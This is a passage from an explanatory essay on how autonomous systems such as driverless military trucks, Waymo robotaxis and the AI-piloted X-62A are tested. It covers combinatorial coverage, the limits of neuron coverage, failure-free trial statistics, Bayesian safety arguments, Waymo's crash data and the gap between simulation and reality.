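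Combinatorial testing has a more limited goal. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the method's main tool, the covering array. This is a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors (or three or more, if the tester has the resources) appears at least once. Ten factors with five values each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so a two-way array has to include 1,125 value pairs. It needs at least 25 tests, because each test can contain only one of the 25 combinations for a given pair of factors. With ten factors, some value pairs have to repeat across tests, so in practice the array needs a few dozen tests.

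Forty tests are far fewer than 9.8 million, but they miss most three-way combinations of values. The same ten factors have 15,000 of these combinations. Each test covers 120, so 40 tests cover at most 4,800, or 32 per cent. If the truck fails only when it is dark, it is raining and the worker signals with a bare hand, a suite that covers every pair will more likely than not miss the failure. The 40 tests cover about four in a million of the complete ten-way combinations.

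Testers accept this because they assume that most failures come from the interaction of only a few factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) collected data that allow a demanding test of pair coverage. They asked four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in five ways (such as blur) at four strengths, altered the wording of each question in five ways (such as typing errors) at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations for every question. With the complete results, they could replay any smaller test suite and count what it would have missed.

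In the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that passed under every change made on its own failed under at least one combination of changes, even though fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on those questions failed. An average would have hidden this almost completely. Suites of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Random suites of 25 tests found about 43 per cent, so covering every pair helped, but it did not reliably show whether the testers had found the failures.

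The result also depends on how Wan and Wang described the inputs. They treated the kind and the strength of each change as separate factors, four in all, and 25 tests were enough to cover the pairs. If they had treated "altered photograph" and "altered question" as two factors with twenty values each, pair coverage would have required all 400 tests, even though the models and their failures would have been the same. A claim of "100 per cent coverage" therefore means little without the list of factors and values. The percentages for missed failures come from fairly small models answering single questions, so they should not be used to estimate missed failures in a self-driving truck.

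### Choosing which tests to run

Since testers can't run everything, they choose, and different ways of choosing find different faults.

Designed experiments are the standard approach, and Pentagon regulations require statistical test design of this kind. If a test has three factors with two values each (day or night, dry or wet, sign or bare hand), eight runs cover every combination. The tester can measure how darkness affects the distance at which the truck reacts to the worker by comparing the average of the four night runs with the average of the four day runs. The same eight runs also give the effects of rain and of the signal, and they show whether darkness matters more in the wet. Four well-chosen runs can still estimate all three effects, but each estimate is then mixed up with an interaction. For example, an apparent effect of the bare hand might really be the effect of darkness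 and rain together.

The Department calls coverage the most important problem that these techniques can address. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that the techniques can guarantee adequate coverage, because the behaviour of such systems is too complex and nonlinear. The two positions are compatible. A designed experiment efficiently shows which factors matter and in which direction, but its predictions for conditions between the tested points hold only if performance changes smoothly. A learned classifier may not meet that condition, because a small change in the picture can switch its output from "worker" to "post".

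Boundary search looks for the conditions at which the truck switches between stopping correctly and driving on. The tester finds one simulated setting where it stops and another where it drives on, then concentrates new runs between them. If the truck fails when the worker comes into view at 10 metres and succeeds at 100, halving the gap seven times locates the change to within a metre. Search software does the same with many factors at once, and the team uses the results to decide where to spend its expensive days on the track. The method needs a simulation that represents the truck well enough. It can also miss an isolated pocket of failure surrounded by successes, because no nearby result directs the search there.

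Such pockets exist, so testing only the harshest conditions can miss failures in milder ones. Wan and Wang looked at questions that passed under each change on its own and under all 25 combinations that used both changes at full strength. Of these, 14 per cent in one Qwen model and 11 per cent in the other still failed at some weaker setting. This is partly because the researchers generated each strength separately, so a mild setting could misspell a different word from a severe one. Weather may have a similar effect, since drizzle and a downpour don't put drops on the same parts of a lens.

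In adversarial testing, a person or a program tries to make the system fail. For the truck, a search program might vary the worker's stance, clothing and background until the truck drives straight on, or a team of soldiers might try to lure it off its route. Haugh and colleagues consider this especially important for defence, where rare but catastrophic failures are harder to avoid than in commercial use. An enemy has every reason to look for such failures. Engineers can reproduce and study a failure found this way, but they can't tell from the number found how often such failures would occur in ordinary service. Finding none may only mean that the testers didn't think of the right attacks, and the Department cautions that their assumptions about an adversary may be wrong.

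Records of earlier failures can help too. When Wan and Wang ordered their tests by what had made other models fail, 25 tests found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65 to 68 per cent when they ran the strongest changes first. A company on its third generation of trucks would have such records, but a company building its first truck would have to collect them through its own testing.

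Formal methods remove the need to choose test cases, because a mathematical proof covers every case its model allows. Engineers might prove that the truck's software never commands more than 20 km/h while its "road works" setting is on. They can't prove in the same way that the setting comes on whenever there are road works, because nobody can define a road worker in terms of camera pixels. Haugh and colleagues add that the techniques work only on systems up to a certain size, and that any change to the software may invalidate the proof.

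### Coverage inside a learned component

Programmers also measure coverage of the code itself, as the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. If the truck's planner contained the rule "if a worker is waving and the lane is clear, cross; otherwise wait", branch coverage would show whether the tests had tried both outcomes. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reason for measuring this, which is that tests that run more statements have a better chance of exposing a fault.

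This connection doesn't hold for a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and a typical network runs the same instructions whether the picture contains a road worker or a cow. One photograph can therefore bring statement coverage close to 100 per cent. What the network does with a road worker depends on the numbers it learned in training, which statement coverage doesn't measure. The Department still values code coverage for ordinary software components, but says it doesn't necessarily indicate whether the whole system has been tested adequately.

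In 2017 the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. This is the share of a network's neurons, its small computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen successors, based on ranges of output, whole layers or changes over time. All these measures rest on the assumption that tests which exercise more of the network's internal behaviour are more likely to reveal its mistakes.

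Recent evidence for that assumption is weak. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. If coverage tracked failure, inputs that made a model go wrong should have raised it much more than inputs containing harmless noise, but the difference was 0.32 per cent. Using neuron coverage to guide the creation of new tests raised the yield of inputs that fooled the model by less than 5 per cent. Ren and colleagues call the measures "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. The measures seemed to respond mostly to novelty, and they did better at showing whether a set of tests was varied, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups on one test of diversity and 30 of 33 on another.

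In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found a more basic defect in NeuraL Coverage, a leading measure published in 2023. It violates two principles of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the score and that running the same tests in a different order should not change it. They also questioned how the original study had ranked the test suites it used as evidence.

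These experiments used language models, which differ from a truck's camera software, and a better measure than neuron coverage may yet appear. For now, a team that adds photographs of road crews until neuron coverage reaches 95 per cent has some evidence that its photographs are varied, but very little that they include the ones the truck would get wrong.

### Narrowing the task

Testers can approve a truck for some roads without approving it for all of them. The Department recommends task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as instructors qualify a trainee in stages. They judge whether the system can carry out the task in realistic scenarios, rather than checking individual requirements, and withhold the certificate for any task where the evidence is insufficient. They might first certify the truck for daytime runs between two depots on the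 same base, then for night driving, and much later for public roads with repair crews.

Narrowing the task greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If the first certificate fixes six of the ten factors and allows three values for each of the other four, only 81 combinations remain, and a team could drive them all within a few days. Sparrow and colleagues agree that conventional testing works well when a system depends on few inputs, as anti-lock brakes and hands-free parking do, but they expect the difficulty to return as cars combine more sensors and control more of their own actions. The argument's third premise, that present testing can't give enough confidence, is therefore much weaker for a narrow task than for a broad one.

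A certificate that covers only some conditions makes the truck less useful. Suppose 15 of every 100 deliveries run into something outside the certificate. The truck completes the other 85 alone, but nobody can tell beforehand which 15 will need help, so the army has to keep a remote driver on call for all 100. Certificates also take work to produce. The Department lists the time and money that realistic scenarios require, and it accepts that judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

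A narrow certificate also depends on the truck staying within the certified limits. If the certificate excludes road works, the truck still has to recognise them in order to stop, and recognising them is much of the perception problem that the exclusion was supposed to avoid. Staff on a base can keep repair crews off the route, but that isn't possible on a public road or a battlefield.

Users may also want a system to do more than the testers approved. The Department recalls that the designers of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb meant it for stationary targets such as buildings, and that aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A driverless truck has no crew to work out a new use. If a commander wanted to send it down a public road at night, the testers would have to find out whether it could cope, and they could learn very little about that from 81 successful daytime runs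 on a base.

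## How much failure-free operation proves

A driverless truck that fails on one trip in 27, on average, still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 81 trips in a row without a failure. A clean run of 81 trips between two depots is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, even about future trips on the same roads. Testers can calculate how long a clean run has to be to support a given claim about reliability. For failures as rare as road deaths, it has to be far longer than a company could reasonably drive before launching a service.

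### The basic bound

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, which could be a trip, a mile or an hour of flight. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system with failure rate p would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

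(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The testers therefore need about 3/p trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 such trials. If failures occur, they need more trials, about 4.7/p with one failure, 6.3/p with two and 7.8/p with three.

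Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a system with failure rate p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

Before the 2003 war, the Army would have needed about 60,000 representative flights without a mistake to show that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. That was far more than it had flown or simulated.

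The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Civil aviation has a much stricter target for its most critical equipment, which must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that equipment meets this target requires three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Fleet size helps explain why the target is so strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

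### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. A hundred trucks running the same software on the same road on the same foggy morning don't provide a hundred independent trials, because a condition that makes one truck fail will probably make the others fail too.

The trials also have to match the conditions of use in roughly the right proportions. A million miles driven in dry weather is little evidence of how a vehicle will perform in snow. A team therefore can't count runs from boundary search or adversarial testing as trials in the formula unless it knows how often such difficult cases come up in service.

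The system must stay the same throughout. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software, and driverless cars get frequent updates.

Counting failures also requires recognising them. This is easy when someone dies but harder when a safety driver takes over, because engineers then have to work out what the car would have done alone. A mistake here would make the failure count inaccurate.

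### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, examined the aviation problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

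Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. If the software receives one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli add that somebody has to decide whether each output was right, which may take longer than producing it.

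Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models. These predict how reliable the latest version of a program is from how the gaps between failures lengthen as a team fixes bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

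Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and they saw no way to rule that out except to run the software for a long time again.

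They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about the software should, after t hours without failure, expect a 50% chance of another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours, for example, support a 50% chance of a thousand more. An observer who claims a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed that claim before the test.

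A developer's track record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh system misses its target. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

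Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence then depended more on whether the simulator and the test oracle were right. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. It would be absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which may need only a few lines of code, and to air traffic control, which is an enormous network.

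Where the required failure rate is extremely low, the 1993 papers thus strongly support the argument's third premise, that present testing can't supply enough confidence. They support it much less where an occasional failure is tolerable.

### RAND's calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year in total. The table gives the mileage needed to support each of three claims at 95 per cent confidence, and the time this fleet would take to drive it.

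| Claim to demonstrate | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate, if similar to the human rate, is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
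| The car's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Other writers sometimes say that proving a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles of driving, and sometimes 11 billion. Both numbers are in the report, and they differ in how likely the test is to succeed. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car that is 20 per cent safer would cause about 43. To prove that it was safer, the car would have to cause no more than roughly 43 deaths, and by chance it would exceed that number about half the time. A company that wanted an 80 per cent chance of proving the improvement would have to drive 11 billion miles.

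Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. Showing that a car is 5 per cent safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, a distance Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". The death rate for human drivers has also changed since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a company could spend decades showing that its cars beat a standard that human drivers had meanwhile improved on.

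Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles could be enough to bound their rate. But the first row of the table applies only if the car causes no injuries, and a real car will eventually cause one.

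### Giving credit for evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation treats a car that engineers have checked for years the same as one built last week. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that takes the earlier checks into account.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the results may barely change the prior, so any careless assumption in it carries through to the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives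 the least favourable conclusion.

For a record with no deaths, the least favourable prior assumes that the good cars are only just 100 times safer than humans and that the bad ones are barely worse than humans. Of all bad cars, these are the most likely to get through the test without killing anyone.

If 100 car designs, 90 good and 10 bad, each drive 69 million miles, about 89 of the good designs and 5 of the bad ones will finish without a death. Bad designs then make up about 5 per cent of those with clean records, so an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that a design with a clean record is at least as safe as a human driver. This takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

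The assessor was already 90 per cent confident before the driving began, and the driving raised that to 95 per cent. An assessor who began 95 per cent confident would need no miles, while one who began only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million, far more than under RAND's method. The saving is therefore justified only as far as the initial 90 per cent confidence is.

In a longer version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest where those grounds might come from. A car can carry a separate safety system that only has to stop the car. Such a system could avoid machine learning and be simple enough to verify by established methods. Assessors could then ask how many similar systems, after similar checks, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults. But the team wrote in 2019 that no one had solved the problem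 of justifying prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

After a single death, the formula with the same 90 per cent prior requires about 1.56 billion miles to show that the car is as safe as a human driver, more than 22 times the figure for a clean record. The rule in the first part of this section would require about 435 million. The figure is so high because the least favourable prior changes once there has been a death. It now assumes that the good cars are almost perfect, with one death per million billion miles, so a death is nearly inexplicable unless the car is one of the bad ones. If the good cars were exactly 100 times safer than humans, about 500 million miles would be enough. Much of the extra mileage therefore comes from an extreme assumption about how safe a good car could be. Zhao and colleagues defend this caution as being in the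 public interest, and they show that the more usual priors make implicit optimistic assumptions.

The method is practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, where an acceptable failure rate might be one per 1,000 miles. With a strong prior, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's taxi business has driven almost 275 million miles, a distance that in 2016 seemed impossible to drive as a test. Quartz reported in July 2026, citing the Los Angeles Times, that Waymo's cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers. Waymo has since updated the figures to June, reporting 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and 95 per cent fewer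 such crashes.

Waymo counts any crash in which one of its cars makes contact, whoever is at fault, unless the car is parked in a valid parking space. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. By its calculation, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Together with the 95 per cent reduction, this implies that Waymo had 3 and that the human benchmark was about 58. A count of 3 can vary a good deal by chance, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a standard 95 per cent interval still puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent.

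Waymo had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries of any severity than the benchmark predicts, or 841 fewer crashes. It had 93 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles human drivers would have had about ten, so having none is impressive. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a driver no better than average would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles show only that Waymo's rate is below 0.35 per million miles, a limit higher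 than the human rate of 0.22.

More recent crashes show how easily those zeros could change. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, describes a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026 in which an SUV crossed three lanes at speed and hit a Waymo. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. The Machine Record also lists a crash in Atlanta in October, when a speeding car struck another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo. If police reports confirm the injuries, both crashes will count against Waymo. One crash would barely change the Los Angeles result, but it would replace Atlanta's "100 per cent fewer" with a figure too uncertain to mean much.

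### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. It says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference, and a rough calculation supports this. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could only claim a rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is slightly above the human rate.

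In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Counting that crash raises the upper limit to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so Waymo can have had at most three fatal crashes by June, unless there were others for which it couldn't obtain a police report. With three, the limit would be about 2.9. Given this mileage, Waymo's death rate could therefore be well below the human rate or somewhat above it.

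These limits are approximate, because RAND's rate covers all American road deaths, including those on motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo counts its own vehicles' crashes on city streets. The limits also take no account of who was to blame. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a collision in Phoenix in November 2026 in which an oncoming vehicle struck a stopped Waymo and left three people in hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Local television reported that the most seriously injured person was the driver of the oncoming vehicle. A death in such a crash would be almost no evidence of how well Waymo's software drives, but it would count the same as the death of a pedestrian whom the software failed to detect.

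A car that avoids 95 per cent of serious crashes probably avoids many fatal ones too. Waymo's cars don't speed or drive drunk, which removes two leading causes of road deaths. But estimating the death rate from serious injuries requires assuming that the car's remaining crashes are no more likely to kill than a human driver's. A machine could in principle avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still make a rare kind of mistake that is usually fatal, and three serious crashes are too few to reveal such a pattern.

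Waymo also cites a simulation study of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is accurate, this is good evidence about how the software handles mistakes that people make. The study can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because every crash in the sample was between human drivers.

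More driving could show fairly soon whether Waymo reduces deaths. RAND's estimate of billions of miles is for a car that is 20 per cent safer. If Waymo cuts deaths by 80 per cent from the national rate, about 580 million miles would give it a better than four in five chance of showing some reduction. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, nine times as fast as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

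### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's human benchmark is a less close match than Quartz implied when it described the human drivers as travelling identical routes in the same period. Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

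The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend with a new car would want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the traffic that exists, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims over 25 million miles do allow a comparison with newer vehicles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

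The benchmark would have to be badly biased to reverse the main result. Chance could explain the difference only if human drivers' true rate of serious crashes were less than a sixth of Waymo's estimate. Some errors also make Waymo look less safe by comparison. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact, and it doesn't correct for this in the figures for serious injuries.

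According to Quartz, analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, without undermining the comparison on those roads. For example, none of the five areas gets much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor its benchmark contains evidence about driving in snow.

The record also reflects the whole service, including the people who assist the software. When a car meets something it can't interpret, it can ask a person in a remote centre for information. Waymo says an independent audit found this arrangement consistent with industry practice and with calling the cars autonomous. But the crash rate doesn't measure how the cars would perform without that help, which matters for an army truck whose radio link an enemy might jam.

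Waymo pools the results of many software versions, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't describe the version on the road today. The company responds that safety researchers commonly pool versions, even across manufacturers, and that it evaluates every new release separately before using it. Splitting the record by version would leave too few serious crashes to compare.

Some failures never appear in a crash count. San Francisco fire officials complained in 2023 that driverless taxis were getting in the way of their crews. In 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children, and Waymo issued a software recall that December. The same month, its cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo points out that it counts any crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo stopped in the road. But that count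 would not include a death caused by a blocked ambulance, or a car illegally passing a school bus when no child happened to be crossing.

Critics quoted in the press coverage also want more independent evaluations, since Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports. Regulators can investigate if those look inconsistent.

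### Before the first driverless trip

Waymo could collect this evidence only by carrying passengers without a driver, so the evidence can't have justified the decision to start. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues reported that the company had driven more than 20 million test miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died and the software had never changed, 20 million miles could only have shown a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, which would be ample under RAND's formula if simulated miles were as informative as real ones, but nobody has shown that they are.

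Waymo says it decides whether a release is "safe enough" before launch, through internal tests and a structured safety argument, and uses its crash record as a check afterwards. A good record makes that process more credible the next time Waymo uses it, for a new city or a new version of the software. The record could also help justify a strong prior under Zhao and colleagues' method, but a company launching its first car has no such record.

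Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the objection that a car company testing on public roads shouldn't excuse deaths by pointing to human drivers, just as a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. But the expected harm depends on the size of the trial. If a new car were twice as deadly as human drivers, its first million miles would cause about 0.02 deaths on average, while 275 million miles would cause about six. A small fleet therefore limits the harm if the decision to deploy is wrong, but even a car this dangerous would almost certainly drive its first million miles without a death.

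## Whether test results hold in service

Waymo's crash record comes from the same streets where its taxis carry passengers. Most autonomous systems have no such record when officials have to decide whether to approve them, so the officials rely on earlier tests done elsewhere, often on an older version of the software. To predict behaviour in the field from these tests, they have to assume that the test conditions resembled the conditions of use, that the system is still the one the testers examined, and that its behaviour doesn't depend on circumstances the testers could not set. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction can be wrong even if every test result is accurate.

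### Simulated trials and the reality gap

Sometimes the conditions differ because users change the system's job. The Department of Defense imagines a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but that commanders later need where GPS doesn't work. Similarly, a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain.

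More often, the conditions differ because the test only imitated the job. Nobody can put a driverless supply truck through thousands of near-collisions with real road workers, so testers use a simulator. Typically, a computer model of the road generates the picture the truck's camera would capture. The truck's software, ideally the exact version that will run in the vehicle, processes the picture and commands the steering and brakes. A model of the vehicle then calculates how far the truck moves, and the cycle repeats.

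An error in either model can invalidate the trial. If the simulated truck stops too quickly on wet gravel, or the simulated road leaves out the glare from a reflective vest, the software may pass a trial that it would fail outdoors. Engineers call this difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. The Department attributes it to real-world uncertainties, interactions and behaviour by other agents that the simulation doesn't account for.

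Testers like to run simulations faster than real time to get through more trials, but some decision-making software works properly only at its normal speed. Detailed models of motion and terrain take longer to calculate, so testers often have to give up some accuracy to gain speed.

A simulator can be valid for one purpose but not for another, so validation starts with a specific question, such as how much distance the truck needs to stop on a wet road. The testers then run the real truck and the simulator under the same range of conditions and compare the results.

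The Department advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the real truck and the simulated truck both take 20 metres to stop on average, but the standard deviation is 3 metres for the real truck and only half a metre for the simulated one. If the distances follow a normal distribution and a worker is standing 26 metres ahead, the real truck would hit the worker about once in 44 attempts, while the simulated truck would practically never do so. A tester who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

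The testers also look for conditions in which the simulator's errors are all in the same direction. If the simulated truck always stops too soon in rain, they can correct the model or stop using it for rain. They have to repeat the comparison whenever the truck or its surroundings change. A simulator that predicts stopping distances well may still draw road workers too crudely to test whether the camera software would recognise a real one. The Department prefers simulators that the government owns, so that the developer's goals don't influence the results.

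The main difficulty is that testers can compare a simulator with reality only in conditions they can safely reproduce, but they need the simulator most for conditions too dangerous to reproduce. A model that matches a hundred real stops at 30 km/h might still mispredict an emergency stop at 80 km/h. The Department therefore warns against relying too heavily on simulation and recommends it as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

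*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, points out that live tests are limited by how many scenarios they include and how long they last. A week on a test track, for example, gives accurate information about only a small number of situations.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

Testers can combine the two approaches in what the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. The live parts use real equipment and people in a real place. In the virtual parts, real people operate simulated equipment, and in the constructive parts, a computer simulates both. For example, the supply truck could drive round a real course while a soldier in a simulator drives a simulated vehicle behind it and a computer sends simulated drones to attack both. The truck's software would receive data about the drones as if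 its sensors had detected them.

Such a test exposes the truck to a simulated attack without hurting anyone, but it provides good evidence only about the real parts. The truck's brakes and steering work as they would in service, but its response to the drones is realistic only if the computer imitates the drones and sensor data well. The Department advises teams to begin with mostly simulated parts and add real ones as the system matures.

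Test teams can also test the software in a substitute vehicle before putting it in the intended one. For aircraft, the Department suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small, cheap drone, a converted fighter, and finally the aircraft that will go into service. Engineers already know how the substitute flies, so if something goes wrong, they can more easily tell whether the software caused it. But the results may not apply fully to the final aircraft, which handles differently and has different sensors.

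### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The best-known converted fighter is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The US military used it to test how well AI pilots trained in simulation would fly a real jet.

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, started a programme on AI air combat in 2019. In August 2020 it held a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations loaded their programs into the X-62A and flew it over several days. Its opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The team had planned to use smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more.

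The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences or give their size. An official in a related programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory stressed that AI pilots trained in simulation have to fly real aircraft so that engineers can compare the flights with the simulations. The X-62A's safety system let that team update an AI pilot after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

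DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the DARPA programme's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the X-62A was dogfighting against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

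The 21 flights were good evidence that a learned program could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an immediate disaster, which many people had doubted, but they are weak evidence of how often something would go wrong. The software kept changing, so the final version had flown far fewer than 21 flights. Even if one unchanged program had flown all 21 without an intervention, the formula for failure-free trials would support only the claim that safety pilots would have to step in on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights.

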